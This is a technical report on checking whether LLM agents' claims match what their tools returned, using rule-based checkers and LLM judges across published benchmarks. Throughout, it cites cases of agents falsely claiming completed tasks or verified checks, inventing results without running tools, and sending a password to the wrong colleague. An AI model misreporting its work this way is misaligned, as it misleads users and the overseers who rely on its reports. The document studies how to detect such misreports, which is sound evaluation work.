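# Checking an agent's claims about tool outputs against the conversation, and the effect on repeated tool calls

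## How an agent calls tools and reports what they return

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, chooses an action, and reads the result. Most of its actions are tool calls. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query, a web search, or a function that issues refunds, and a tool call is a structured request to run it that contains the tool's name and arguments. Developers connect models to tools because a model by itself cannot look up today's stock level or change a record. The agent also has to report what the tools returned, whether to a customer, to a developer, or in notes for its own later steps, and these reports can be false even when every tool worked.

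Unlike ordinary factual mistakes, errors of this kind can be checked without outside knowledge. If a support agent says the order database returned "packed", someone can check that by looking at what the database returned, whereas checking a model's claim about the boiling point of ethanol requires consulting chemistry. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or world knowledge, from overclaiming, which they can check against the agent's own tool records. Those records are already in the model's context.

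The present form of the loop dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between free-text reasoning, called thoughts, and actions such as searching Wikipedia. Each search result was added to the text before the model wrote its next thought. Developers have since trained models on dedicated formats for tool calls, so prompts mostly no longer include the hand-written examples that ReAct needed, but the order of events is the same.

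### One turn of the loop

Take a shop's support agent, and a customer who asks where order 4417 is. Before the model produces anything, the software around it, known as the harness, puts together a text: the shop's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message. The model then writes a line or two of reasoning, perhaps that it needs the order's status, and after that a call. In the format that Hugging Face's *Tool use* documents for one open model, the call is a piece of JSON (a common notation for structured data) between two markers that open and close it:

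`{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 4417}}`

For short, this is get_order(4417). At this point nothing has happened in the shop's database, because the model has only written some text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract: the model emits a request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result flows back into the conversation. So the harness reads the request, queries the database and appends what comes back:

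`{"status":"packed","items":3,"total":60.00,"carrier":"DHL"}`

This text is the observation. The harness then sends the model everything, from the instructions through the new observation, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats if the model requests another tool and ends when it writes an answer, such as "Your order is packed and will go out with DHL".

Some notation will help later. Write p for the prompt (instructions, tool descriptions and the customer's message), aᵢ for the i-th call and oᵢ for its observation. The context before step t, meaning the text the model can see when it chooses its next action, is then

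cₜ = (p, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)).

In the example, a₁ is get_order(4417), o₁ is the order record, and c₂ = (p, (a₁, o₁)). Yao and colleagues put the observation first, as (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), because each of their steps starts from something the agent observes. Pairing each observation with the call that produced it makes claims easier to check. The agent's reasoning is also in the context, but the formula omits it because reasoning runs no tool and so has no observation.

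### The context and the tool log

The formula assumes that nothing has been removed from the context, which stops being true in long runs. Models have a maximum context length, and their answers tend to get worse well before they reach it, so harnesses remove some of the content. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one method. Once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes), the service replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text. By default it keeps the three most recent results. The developer's application still holds the full history.

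A run then has two records: the context, which is what the model can see now, and the tool log, where the software keeps every call and its result, whether or not the model can still see them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each entry of such a log as a tool name, its arguments, the result and the step number. Suppose the support agent looks up order 4417 at the start and then makes forty more calls on the customer's other problems. The log still holds the total of 60.00, but a placeholder may have replaced it in the context. In that case, if the agent states the total, an auditor can check the figure against the log, but the model could not have read it from the context.

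A value can also be in the software's records without ever having entered the context. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that run a simulator and then answer a multiple-choice question. For questions with numeric answers, it splits success into three rates: how often one of the agent's own simulations printed the right value, how often the agent then saw that value, and how often the agent chose it after seeing it. Accuracy is the product of the three, plus whatever the agent got right by guessing without the value in view. If each rate were 90 percent, the product would be 73 percent. The split is useful because it separates failures that have different remedies, such as never opening the output file, which is a retrieval problem, and reading the value but answering with something else, which is a reporting problem.

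### Where an agent restates an observation

An agent most obviously reports what a tool returned in its final answer, and even there it rewrites the output. In the example from OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a weather tool returns a temperature field of "25" and a unit field of "C", which the model turns into a sentence giving the weather in Paris today as 25C. The rewriting is easier to see in Hugging Face's version, where the tool returns only the string "22" and the model's reply gives the temperature in Paris, France right now as 22°C. The city and the unit came from the arguments of the call, and "right now" came from the user's question. Because a good report can contain words that appear in no tool output, deciding what counts as a match takes some care.

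Agents also restate observations in their reasoning, which customers don't read. Yao and colleagues list extracting the important parts of an observation as a normal use of a thought. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of the reasoning text of seven models repeated the prompt. With the shortest problems, about 8,000 tokens long, between 20.0 and 43.7 percent of three-item runs of text were copies, and the share rose with problem length for every model. The prompts were long problems rather than tool results, and the figures show how often models repeat text but don't measure how often they get it wrong.

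An agent that misstates what a tool returned can do damage before it reports to anyone. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from its conversation with Mike to one with Mark, but the click failed, and the next observation still showed Mike's conversation. The agent proceeded as though it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

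Summaries are a third place where mistakes can enter, and probably the one where they last longest. A harness can ask the model to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. A sample summary in its documentation records that the agent analysed 52 files and that test coverage stood at 67 percent. The tool results behind those numbers are then gone from the context, so later steps have only the summary to rely on. If the support agent's summary wrongly lists order 4417 as "shipped", nothing left in the context contradicts it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summary prompt when the default one drops something that a later turn needs, and Anthropic's page on context editing lists precise recall of early details as a poor fit for compaction. Memory files, in which an agent saves notes before the harness clears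 old results, carry the same risk.

Finally, the agent restates observations in the arguments of later calls. To issue a refund, the model might write refund_order(4417, 60.00), copying one number from the customer's message and the other from o₁. A mistake in either could refund the wrong order or the wrong amount. OpenAI's guide recommends that developers avoid having the model fill in such arguments where they can. If the application already has the order number, the refund tool should not take it as an argument, and ordinary code should supply it.

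### Why restatements can differ from their source

The model generates each of these restatements one token at a time instead of copying it from the record. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins, and that the model only continues this sequence. When the support agent's answer reaches the words "the total was", no program fetches the total field. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "60" is by far the most likely because the record appears earlier in the context. This usually produces the right total, but the context also contains the customer's own guess at the price, and perhaps the totals of two other orders, and nothing in the basic loop compares the finished sentence with the record.

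Exact copying is hard for models in some conditions. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a string and asked for the same string back. Some strings contained only two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Others were lists of 200 to 500 measurements, which the model had to turn into a Python list. All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed on a substantial fraction of inputs that fitted easily into their contexts, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50 percent.

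Wen and colleagues' explanation distinguishes two ways to copy. A model could work out the position it has reached and retrieve the token at the same position in the source. Or it could look at the last few tokens it wrote, find a similar stretch in the source, and write whatever came next there. The second way is easier for the usual model architecture to learn, but it goes wrong when the source contains many similar stretches. They conclude that trained models use both. In one test, they built inputs of length 1,000 by repeating a short block and then flipping some symbols at random. The models copied worse when more of the repetition was left intact.

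The same problem occurs in tool calls. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models a sequence and a single tool, and instructed them to call the tool with an exact copy of the sequence. Beyond a few hundred repeated items, the models passed the wrong argument, and no error message appeared. The paper proposes letting the tool accept a reference to the stored data so that the model never has to reproduce it, which is similar to OpenAI's advice.

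These experiments use long and repetitive material, much of it chosen to be difficult, so they aren't evidence that a current model often garbles a four-digit order number or a one-line record. A table of three hundred near-identical orders would be closer to the test material. For short records, the more worrying misreports are probably of other kinds, such as a status the tool never returned or one that is out of date.

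### Why the final score misses a false report

Most agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) grade the end of a run by checking whether the tests pass or whether the database is in the right state. Suppose the customer's refund fails because the refund tool returns an error. One agent writes that it has refunded 60.00, while another writes that the refund failed and that a colleague will follow up. The database shows no refund in either case, so both agents score zero.

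In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents falsely claim to have completed a task. They took one run per task from five models on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, re-ran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, and compared the result with the agent's closing message. They confirmed 17 false claims of completion for Claude Opus 5, 27 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 35 for Muse Spark 1.2, 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these cases are more serious than others. For 29 of Sonnet's 55, Sediqin and colleagues found no concrete defect behind the claim; typically the agent had announced that all checks passed when its own numbers were already below the passing threshold. They also did not determine whether a model knew that its claim was false. And a claim to have finished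 a task is broader than a claim about what one tool returned. Still, the benchmark gives honest and false reports the same score, so nothing in it would have shown that one model made 17 false claims and another made 55.

Runs that reach the correct answer can also contain false reports. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct runs with correct answers and found hallucinated reasoning or facts in three. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title, then falsely claimed to have independently verified all the constraints in the question. Several of the models that reviewed this run marked it error-free, apparently because the answer was right.

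Grading only the text of an agent's answer is a weak check on whether it reports what the tools returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-examined tests in which the reference for a weather question was a phrase like "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Comparing an answer with that phrase cannot show whether the temperature in the answer is the one the tool returned. Gemini-2.0-Flash, an older model that rarely ran its tools in these tests, scored 63.4 percent under a string-matching rule, but 5.6 percent on the same 306 runs when a program checked the calls and the reported values. A language model acting as grader has the same problem if it sees only the request and the reply. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a grader that reads only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer with one that reads every call and observation. To the first grader, "Your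 order shipped this morning" would look like a complete answer even if the tool had returned "packed".

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring an agent's report separately from its task. For the same work, an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one should earn the same task credit but different reporting scores. Over-hedged reports are included because a score that only penalizes false claims rewards agents for leaving things out. In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only added the supporting import. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error but also omitted the real progress.

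False reports may also lead to extra tool calls. Yao and colleagues had earlier seen ReAct runs in which the model kept generating its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. An agent that has correctly noted the status of order 4417 has little reason to look it up again, and Anthropic's default summary prompt includes a request for information that would prevent duplicate work. But an agent could report every result faithfully and still call get_order(4417) four times, so whether accurate reports reduce repeated calls is a separate question from whether the reports are accurate.

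## When a claim counts as matching the conversation

To count an agent's false reports, we need a rule for deciding which reports are false. The usual term for a claim that passes is "grounded", which means that the conversation so far supports it, given a stated list of allowed derivations.

This definition leaves the checker to choose the evidence E, meaning the parts of the conversation it accepts as support, and the list D of allowed derivations. A claim k is grounded, written E ⊢_D k, if someone can get from E to k using only steps in D. For the shop's support agent, a reasonable E is the context cₜ, which consists of the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, and the calls with their results. A reasonable D consists of rewording, reading a result together with the arguments of its call, counting, sums, averages, and conversions of units or formats. E should contain only material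 from before the claim, so a lookup that the agent makes afterwards can't support it.

With these choices, "order 4417 has three items and comes to 60.00" is grounded. "It has shipped" fails because the record lists the order as packed, and "it will arrive on Tuesday" fails because the conversation contains no evidence for or against it. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which evaluates memory systems for agents, distinguishes these failures by labelling each factual claim supported, unsupported, contradicted or unverifiable.

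### Grounded, correct, current and complete

"Grounded" is easily confused with "true", so this report defines three related terms separately. A claim is correct if it was true when the tool ran, and current if it is true when the agent makes it. A reply is complete if it includes everything the user needed.

Suppose a customer asks for the status of order 4417 and the amount paid. At nine o'clock the agent calls get_order(4417) and receives the usual record, with the status "packed" and the total 60.00. But a clerk had marked the order as packed by mistake, and the goods were still on the shelf. At half past nine the shop cancels the order because an item is out of stock. The agent replies at ten without looking again. Each of these replies has exactly one of the four properties:

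| Reply at ten o'clock | Grounded | Correct | Current | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your order is packed." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Your order is waiting to be packed." | no | yes | no | no |
| "The shop has cancelled your order." | no | no | yes | no |
| "Your order has shipped, and you paid 75.00." | no | no | no | yes |

Only the agent that answers "packed" has reported its tool's output accurately, though its answer misinforms the customer. The agent that announces the cancellation has guessed correctly, so a grounding check should fail its reply even though it is the most useful of the four.

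Published checks also distinguish between whether a claim is true and whether the conversation supports it. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*, the documentation for a grading tool in an open agent toolkit, gives an example in which a user asks what the search results contained about Python. The agent answers that Guido van Rossum created the language in 1991 and that it is the most popular one. The first claim is accurate general knowledge, but the answer scores 0.25 out of 1 because the search results contained neither claim. For questions about images, the toolkit has one evaluator for whether claims are factually right and another for whether the image supports them, as described in Strands Agents' *Multimodal faithfulness evaluator*.

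Grounded claims tend to be truer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT's claims scored highest for factuality (3.47) when the source cited beside them supported them. Claims supported by another cited source scored 3.35, those supported by an uncited search result scored 3.33, and ungrounded claims scored lower. But a grounding check inherits every error in the tool's data, such as the clerk's mistake. It also favours short answers, because an agent that only answers "packed" has few chances to be wrong. The memory evaluation reports that some of its own system's advantage in grounding was associated with differences in how much the systems wrote.

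### Hard cases

Suppose the customer asks for the average price per item and the agent answers 20.00. No tool returned that number, so a checker that searches for the string will flag it wrongly. The answer is grounded if D allows averages, but "each item cost 20.00" would not be, because the three items could have cost 10, 20 and 30. The checker has to redo the arithmetic, and it needs rules for which arithmetic and how much rounding to accept. Some evaluations are much looser. *RankJudge* (2026) checks answers against a reference document, and its grading prompt allows any reasonable inference or synthesis across several statements. A grader with that instruction might well accept "each item cost 20.00".

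Claims of absence are harder. Say a list_orders tool returns a customer's 20 most recent orders out of 58, and the agent reports that there are no orders from March. "I found none in the list I received" is grounded. "You have no orders from March" needs the whole list, and the checker can only tell that the list is partial if the tool returns a count or a marker that more results follow. There are at least three published rules for absence:

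- Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, use an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) and tell it to accept "I couldn't find X" when the tool returned an error or an empty result.
- *VAKRA* (2026) accepts a claim that information is missing only if the document really lacks it.
- *RankJudge* leaves negative claims out altogether unless the document contradicts them, because absence is not verifiable claim by claim.

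The *VAKRA* rule gives opposite results for the truncated list, depending on whether "the document" means the 20 orders returned or all 58. The rule about errors also needs to distinguish "I couldn't find the order", which is fair after a timeout, from "there is no such order", which is not.

The checker has to match the order, the field and the value together, because a value that a tool returned may belong to a different order. Suppose the agent has also called get_order(4471), which returned another customer's order with a total of 85.00, and now tells the first customer that order 4417 came to 85.00. The checker also needs to see the calls, because the record that get_order returns contains no order number, and only the call's argument shows which order the total belongs to. Somerstep and colleagues give their judge each call paired with its output. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of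 the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, likewise describes a hallucination check whose evidence includes the calls.

An agent can draw a reasonable inference from a tool's output but falsely attribute it to the tool. From the status "packed", an agent might fairly conclude that the parcel probably hasn't left yet. But if it writes "the system shows that DHL hasn't collected it", its claim about the system is false even if DHL hasn't collected the parcel. A checker of tool reports should therefore test the attribution separately. It also has to decide how much inference to allow. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) has a rubric for judging what an agent's memory asserts about a user. The rubric accepts a conclusion that an ordinary reader would draw from several independent signals and rejects one that rests on a single weak signal or overstates its certainty. By that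 standard, "it will arrive tomorrow" fails because it is only plausible. A checker can also be too strict. The Strands documentation lists reasonable inferences marked as unfaithful among its common issues.

If a customer writes that he paid 65.00 and the agent repeats the figure without looking it up, the claim passes ADK's check, which counts the user's prompt as evidence, along with the developer's instructions and the tool definitions. It fails under Somerstep and colleagues' judge, which accepts only tool outputs. Whether the claim should pass depends on its wording, because "you mentioned paying 65.00" needs only the customer's message as support, whereas "our records show 65.00" needs a record. The checker must therefore decide which sources can support which kinds of claim. If the agent has looked up the order, the context contains both 65.00 and 60.00. ADK has a "disputed" label,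 separate from "contradictory", presumably for claims that some evidence supports and other evidence contradicts.

A report of an action, such as "I have sent the email", matches the conversation only if the agent had already called the email tool and the result shows success. An agent that never made the call has invented the outcome. *ToolHACE* (2026) has a separate error class for answers that refer to an action no available tool could perform. Vague results are harder to judge. If the tool returned "queued", the agent can claim to have submitted the email, and if it returned nothing, the agent can perhaps claim only that the call ran. The checker therefore needs each tool's documentation to decide what its results mean.

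Looking in the outbox would show whether the claim is correct, but not whether it matches the conversation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. On 477 of its 507 tasks, Thinkingbox checks only the records, not the agent's final message.

The last case is a claim that rests on the agent's own earlier text. For example, the agent may tell the customer that order 4417 has shipped because its own faulty summary lists the order as shipped. The summary is part of the conversation, so a checker that accepts all earlier text as evidence may pass the claim. An audit of Thinkingbox's simulated customers had this problem. Its rules let any earlier visible message support a reply, so the judges could flag an invented detail when it first appeared and then pass it when the customer repeated it. The remedy is to remove the agent's own statements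 from E and trace each claim to a tool result, a user's message or an instruction. Somerstep and colleagues come close to this, because their judge treats all of the agent's messages, intermediate and final, as claims to check.

The same audit shows that the results can depend heavily on how the checker separates invention from harmless elaboration. Any contradiction counted, but an unsupported detail counted only if accepting it could change something important, such as the customer's identity or the correct next action. Two LLM judges, which debated the cases they disagreed on, flagged 1,227 of 19,390 customer messages. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 passed ones. Both confirmed all 60 passes, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. They agreed with each other on 114 of the 120 messages, so people could apply the definition fairly consistently,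 but the models applied it more strictly.

### The visible context or the full tool log

All of these cases depend on the checker knowing which record to use as E. In a long run, it could use either the context or the tool log, and the verdict on a sentence can depend on which it uses. For example, once a placeholder has replaced the record for order 4417 in the context, "the total was 60.00" is grounded in the log but not in the context. The agent may have carried the figure over from one of its own messages, or it may have guessed.

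Checking against the log instead of the context can only add support for a claim that a tool returned some value, but it can add or remove support for a claim of absence. For example, "none of the orders I checked was late" may be true of the three results still in the context but false of the forty in the log.

Which record to use depends on the purpose. Checking against the log shows whether the report agrees with the tools, which is what the customer cares about. Checking against the context shows whether the model had any basis for what it wrote. A developer needs to know that too, because an agent that states totals it can no longer see will probably get one wrong eventually. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* uses the full record. When a claim seems to lack evidence, its evaluation searches the original conversation again before assigning a label. *GroundedGEO* (2026),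 a study of claims in AI-generated search rankings, describes the effect of the opposite rule, where only the supplied evidence counts. If the one item that supports a true claim disappears, even a perfect checker must change the claim's label, so a better checker would not protect the claim.

The checker may also have less of the conversation than the agent had. The Strands documentation warns that its evaluator can miss part of the conversation if the logging software failed to capture every message and tool execution. An accurate claim about the missing part would then look invented.

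### How published evaluations draw the line

Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the case of the misdirected password, judge an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. They count an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent currently observes. If the support agent issues a refund nobody asked for, it is unfaithful to its instructions. If it acts as though order 4417 had shipped when the current record shows "packed", it is unfaithful to an observation. Redoing a completed step is unfaithful to the history, so some repeated tool calls count as hallucinations, as false reports do.

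They don't count an action as hallucinated if it is wrong only because the agent doesn't know the software, plans badly, or has lost part of the history from its limited context. In effect, E is the visible context, so acting wrongly because a result has dropped out of it is an ordinary error.

The researchers ran agents in six simulated environments, including websites and a mock software company, and looked for steps where the context could mislead the agent but also contained enough evidence to avoid the mistake. They saved the complete input at each of these steps and used a language model to write more variants. Each tested model received the saved input and produced one next action. The judge therefore has the same information as the agent. It gives 2 for a faithful action, 0 for a hallucinated one, and 1 for something in between, such as continuing to search without admitting that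 the information might not exist. In one of the failures behind the benchmark, a colleague asked how long some code repositories would be offline, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks", although nothing it had seen supported that figure.

Among the models that completed the whole test, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. When the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have noticed and abandoned, the share ranged from 22.7 to 59.1 percent. These rates don't estimate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the models are long superseded and the researchers chose situations likely to cause hallucinations. On 160 samples, three judge models matched human scores 76 to 77 percent of the time. Because the input is frozen, the test ends before an agent can look anything up, so an agent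 that sensibly decides to do so scores only 1.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for tracing evidence. It divides the grading of a run among several LLM judges (GPA stands for goal, plan and action). The Logical Consistency judge scores from 0 to 3, and a 3 requires every statement to be "directly supported by and traceable to previous data, instructions, or content", with nothing inferred from unstated assumptions. An average price of 20.00 should pass because the figures behind it are in the record, but "each item cost 20.00" should fail because it assumes equal prices. The Tool Calling judge also checks whether the agent interpreted outputs faithfully, and one of its sample errors is an agent that asserts a fact "from the tool" after the search returned no results.

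Neither the Logical Consistency score nor the Tool Calling score isolates grounding. Logical Consistency also covers obedience to system instructions, so its sample errors include a statistic the agent recalled without checking and a plan missing its closing tag. Tool Calling also covers malformed arguments. On 59 test runs in which human annotators had marked 281 errors, the Logical Consistency judge caught 82.9 percent of the errors in its category but only 58.8 percent of the low-impact ones, and the Tool Calling judge caught 96.9 percent of those in its category. These figures don't show how well either judge catches misreported results alone. The judges also read the whole run, with duplicate messages removed to make it fit, so this evaluation is closer to checking claims against the tool log than against what the agent saw at each step.

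The Strands evaluator grades the agent's latest response as a whole, using all earlier messages and tool executions as evidence. Its five levels are "Not At All" (0), "Not Generally" (0.25), "Neutral/Mixed" (0.5), "Generally Yes" (0.75) and "Completely Yes" (1). A response passes at 0.5 or above, which is lenient. In the documentation's example of a mixed response, the agent correctly reports that the search results describe Python as a programming language, then adds without support that it is the fastest one. That response passes with a score of 0.5, and "your order is packed, and it will arrive tomorrow" presumably would too if the tool output showed only that the order was packed.

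Averaging over sentences can hide a serious error in the same way. ADK's check computes the percentage of sentences that are supported or need no support, and by default it looks only at the final response. A five-sentence reply with one false sentence announcing a refund would score 80 percent, enough to meet the threshold in ADK's sample configuration. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* also reports a stricter measure, which counts an answer as fully grounded only if every checkable claim in it is supported. If 90 percent of claims are supported and errors are independent, only about 59 percent of five-claim replies would be fully grounded.

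## Checking claims by rule against the tool log

Jia and colleagues use language models to decide whether an agent's statements match the record, but an ordinary program can do part of this work. It gives the same verdict every time, and when a claim fails, a developer can see which value failed. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the typed values from the answer, such as amounts, dates, counts, identifiers and words from a fixed list (order statuses, for example).
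2. Normalise them, so that "60" and "60.00" become the same number and "three" becomes 3.
3. Find the calls that concern the thing the sentence is about, and look each value up in their observations.
4. If no field matches, try the allowed derivations.
5. Flag whatever is left.

Suppose the answer attaches a value v to a thing x, such as order 4417. Let Oₓ be the observations from calls about x, and let D again be the list of allowed derivations. Then v passes if norm(v) = norm(f) for some field f of the right kind in Oₓ, or if norm(v) = d(Oₓ) for some derivation d in D.

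Suppose the support agent has called get_order(4417) and received the usual record (packed, three items, total 60.00). It then answers: "Order 4417 is packed. The items cost 20.00 each on average, and the parcel will arrive on 12 June." The identifier 4417 matches the argument of the call, so the program knows which record to use. It then checks the other three values:

| Value | Lookup | Derivation | Verdict |
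| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| packed | equals the status field | none needed | supported |
| 20.00 | equals no field | total ÷ items = 60.00 ÷ 3 | derived |
| 12 June | the record has no date | none gives a date | flagged |

The flag means only that the log contains no support for the date.

The derivation step is the easiest one to get wrong. A carelessly written program would use the same division to accept "each item cost 20.00". Allowing many derivations also makes accidental matches likely. Forty order records with two numbers each contain 80 numbers, or 3,160 pairs. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair gives over 12,000 results, and a wrong total will often equal one of them. It's safer to compute only an average when the claim says "average", and to take the inputs from a single record.

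### Deciding when two values are the same

Step 2 also needs a policy on rounding. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for displaying statistics, defines four kinds of match. The number can equal the source exactly, after both are rounded to a stated precision, or after a change of scale, such as converting from thousands. It can also fall within a stated tolerance, but only if the text includes a word like "about". If the source puts a country's growth at 5.7 percent, an answer of 6 percent passes when both are rounded to whole numbers but fails when they are rounded to one decimal. Any number that passes under a stricter policy also passes under a looser one.

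Solatorio also avoids guessing which source a number refers to. The model writes each number together with the identifier of a retrieved data item, and the software that displays the answer compares the number with that item. A number without an identifier appears without a verification mark, even if it is right. This is safe, but coverage depends on how reliably the model adds identifiers. The mark also covers only the number, so an agent could correctly tag 60.00 with the total field of order 4417 and still write that shipping cost 60.00.

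Rules of this kind can work very well on numbers. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) checked 300 generated texts about healthcare shares against the data the model had received. The rules also allowed a number to match after rounding or as the length of a list, but all 6,252 numbers matched exactly. The rules for words did worse, and 79 texts failed one of them because of the word "regulatory" in a statement that "scientific and regulatory event data is unavailable".

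### Gurram's validator

The most complete rule-based check of tool reports is probably Gurram's structured validator, which re-scored 33,583 recorded runs from 13 agents. The agents had used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. For each task, the validator first works out what a correct run would contain, and then tests four components:

- **Tools (T):** the agent made every required call, in the required order where order matters.
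- **Parameters (P):** the calls that ran had the right arguments.
- **State (S):** for tasks that change records, the successful changes are exactly the required ones.
- **Answer (A):** the answer contains every required value, and every typed value in it has support. Simple aggregates and unit conversions count as support.

A run is correct only if all four hold. Suppose the shop's customer asks to have order 4417 refunded if it hasn't shipped. T would require get_order before refund_order, P would require both calls to name order 4417, S would require exactly one refund, and A would compare the amount in the reply with the amount in the record.

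The answer component is stricter than a grounding check because it compares the answer with what the right call returns, whether or not the agent made that call. An agent that looks up the wrong city and accurately reports that city's temperature has made a grounded claim, but it fails A as well as P. The validator's scores therefore measure how often agents do the work correctly, and can't be used to estimate how often they misreport tool outputs.

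This design only works if the program can get the result of the right call. Most of the simulated tools always give the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could run the logged calls again. The simulator reproduced all 10,396 successful observations, apart from the dates in forecasts, which depend on when the call runs. The calendar was an exception because several sessions shared it, so there the validator used the result the agent had received from the correctly specified call.

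Checking by rule also depends on knowing the right call. The benchmark's task files stored a reference sequence of calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 checkable tasks this sequence contradicted the request the agent saw. Often the program that generated the tasks had drawn a second random value instead of reusing the one in the request. Gurram therefore derived the required calls from the request itself. Using the stored sequences instead would have lowered the measured accuracy from 46.8 to 27.5 percent, whereas changing any one of 20 other settings moved it by at most 2.7 points.

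Other benchmarks have the same weakness. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four sets of tool-use tests and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one of these, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark marked this wrong because its developers had set it to look for the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

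### Comparison with string matching, people and LLM judges

Gemini-2.0-Flash did far better under string matching than under the validator because the string rule was loose. It passed an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference, or any of the reference's first three longer words, appeared near the start of the answer. Gemini ran no tool in 94 percent of the 306 runs, but its answers usually named the right city or event, which was enough to pass. The seven models compared scored between 52.6 and 74.2 percent under the string rule and between 5.6 and 77.1 percent under the validator. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.14 (1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones).

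Three people also labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would produce, was 0.877. The validator could score 85 of the 100 runs, and it disagreed with the majority label on 18 of those. Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the replayed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

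The annotators agreed so well because they all had the same references, which described the task without giving the answer. An invented temperature looked equally plausible to all three, so they made the same mistake. In eight of the 18 disagreements, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. In another four, the agent had rightly declined to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that did not exist, and the annotators marked it wrong because the reference was written as if the action had happened. Annotators can therefore agree closely by applying the same standard even if that standard doesn't identify correct answers.

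However, the adjudication relied on the same replayed results as the validator, and Gurram had developed the validator's rules while looking at parts of the data. A mistake in deciding which call a task required could have gone unnoticed in both the adjudication and the validator.

Across 17 combinations of judge model and prompt, LLM judges agreed with the human majority at kappas from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt changed a judge's kappa by up to 0.39. Since the human labels were sometimes wrong, a high kappa may partly reflect a judge repeating the humans' mistakes.

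A further experiment shows how much the choice of grader can change a result. Gurram intercepted the first tool call in a run and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, so the agent received the result of the altered call. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent when measured by the validator. It rose by only 2.5 points when measured by a panel of three LLM judges, and fell by 3.2 points when measured by string matching. An answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference, so string matching had little chance of detecting the error.

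These judges saw only the task descriptions, so the comparison is weak evidence about judges that can read the tool log. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) is a fairer test in this respect because it gave its program and its LLM judges the same evidence about research claims. The program found all 553 planted faults. A judge without a calculator found 61.8 percent of them, and a judge with one found 57.7 percent, although it rarely used the calculator's result. Neither the program nor the judges raised a false alarm on the 19 valid examples. I expect a rule-based checker to do worse on faults that nobody has written a rule for.

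### A rule that needs only the log

A support desk handling live customers has no specification of what each correct run should contain. AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, includes a rule that needs only the tool log. AgentLTL is a language for writing requirements about a run, such as that every search call must eventually have a citation call after it. (LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time.) A program can score a finished run against these requirements, or test each call before it runs and block some violations. The requirement for answers is

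∀ e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

where a is the final answer and τ is the recorded run. The function ent(a) picks out the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) does the same for the tool outputs. In words, every entity in the answer must appear somewhere in what the tools returned.

The rule does rather badly when applied literally to the answer about order 4417. It correctly flags the 12 in "12 June", but it also flags 20.00, because it allows no derivations, and 4417, which appears only in the call's argument. It never checks "packed", because the word is not an identifier, a path or a number. AgentLTL lets developers write their own version of ent, so a shop could fix some of these problems.

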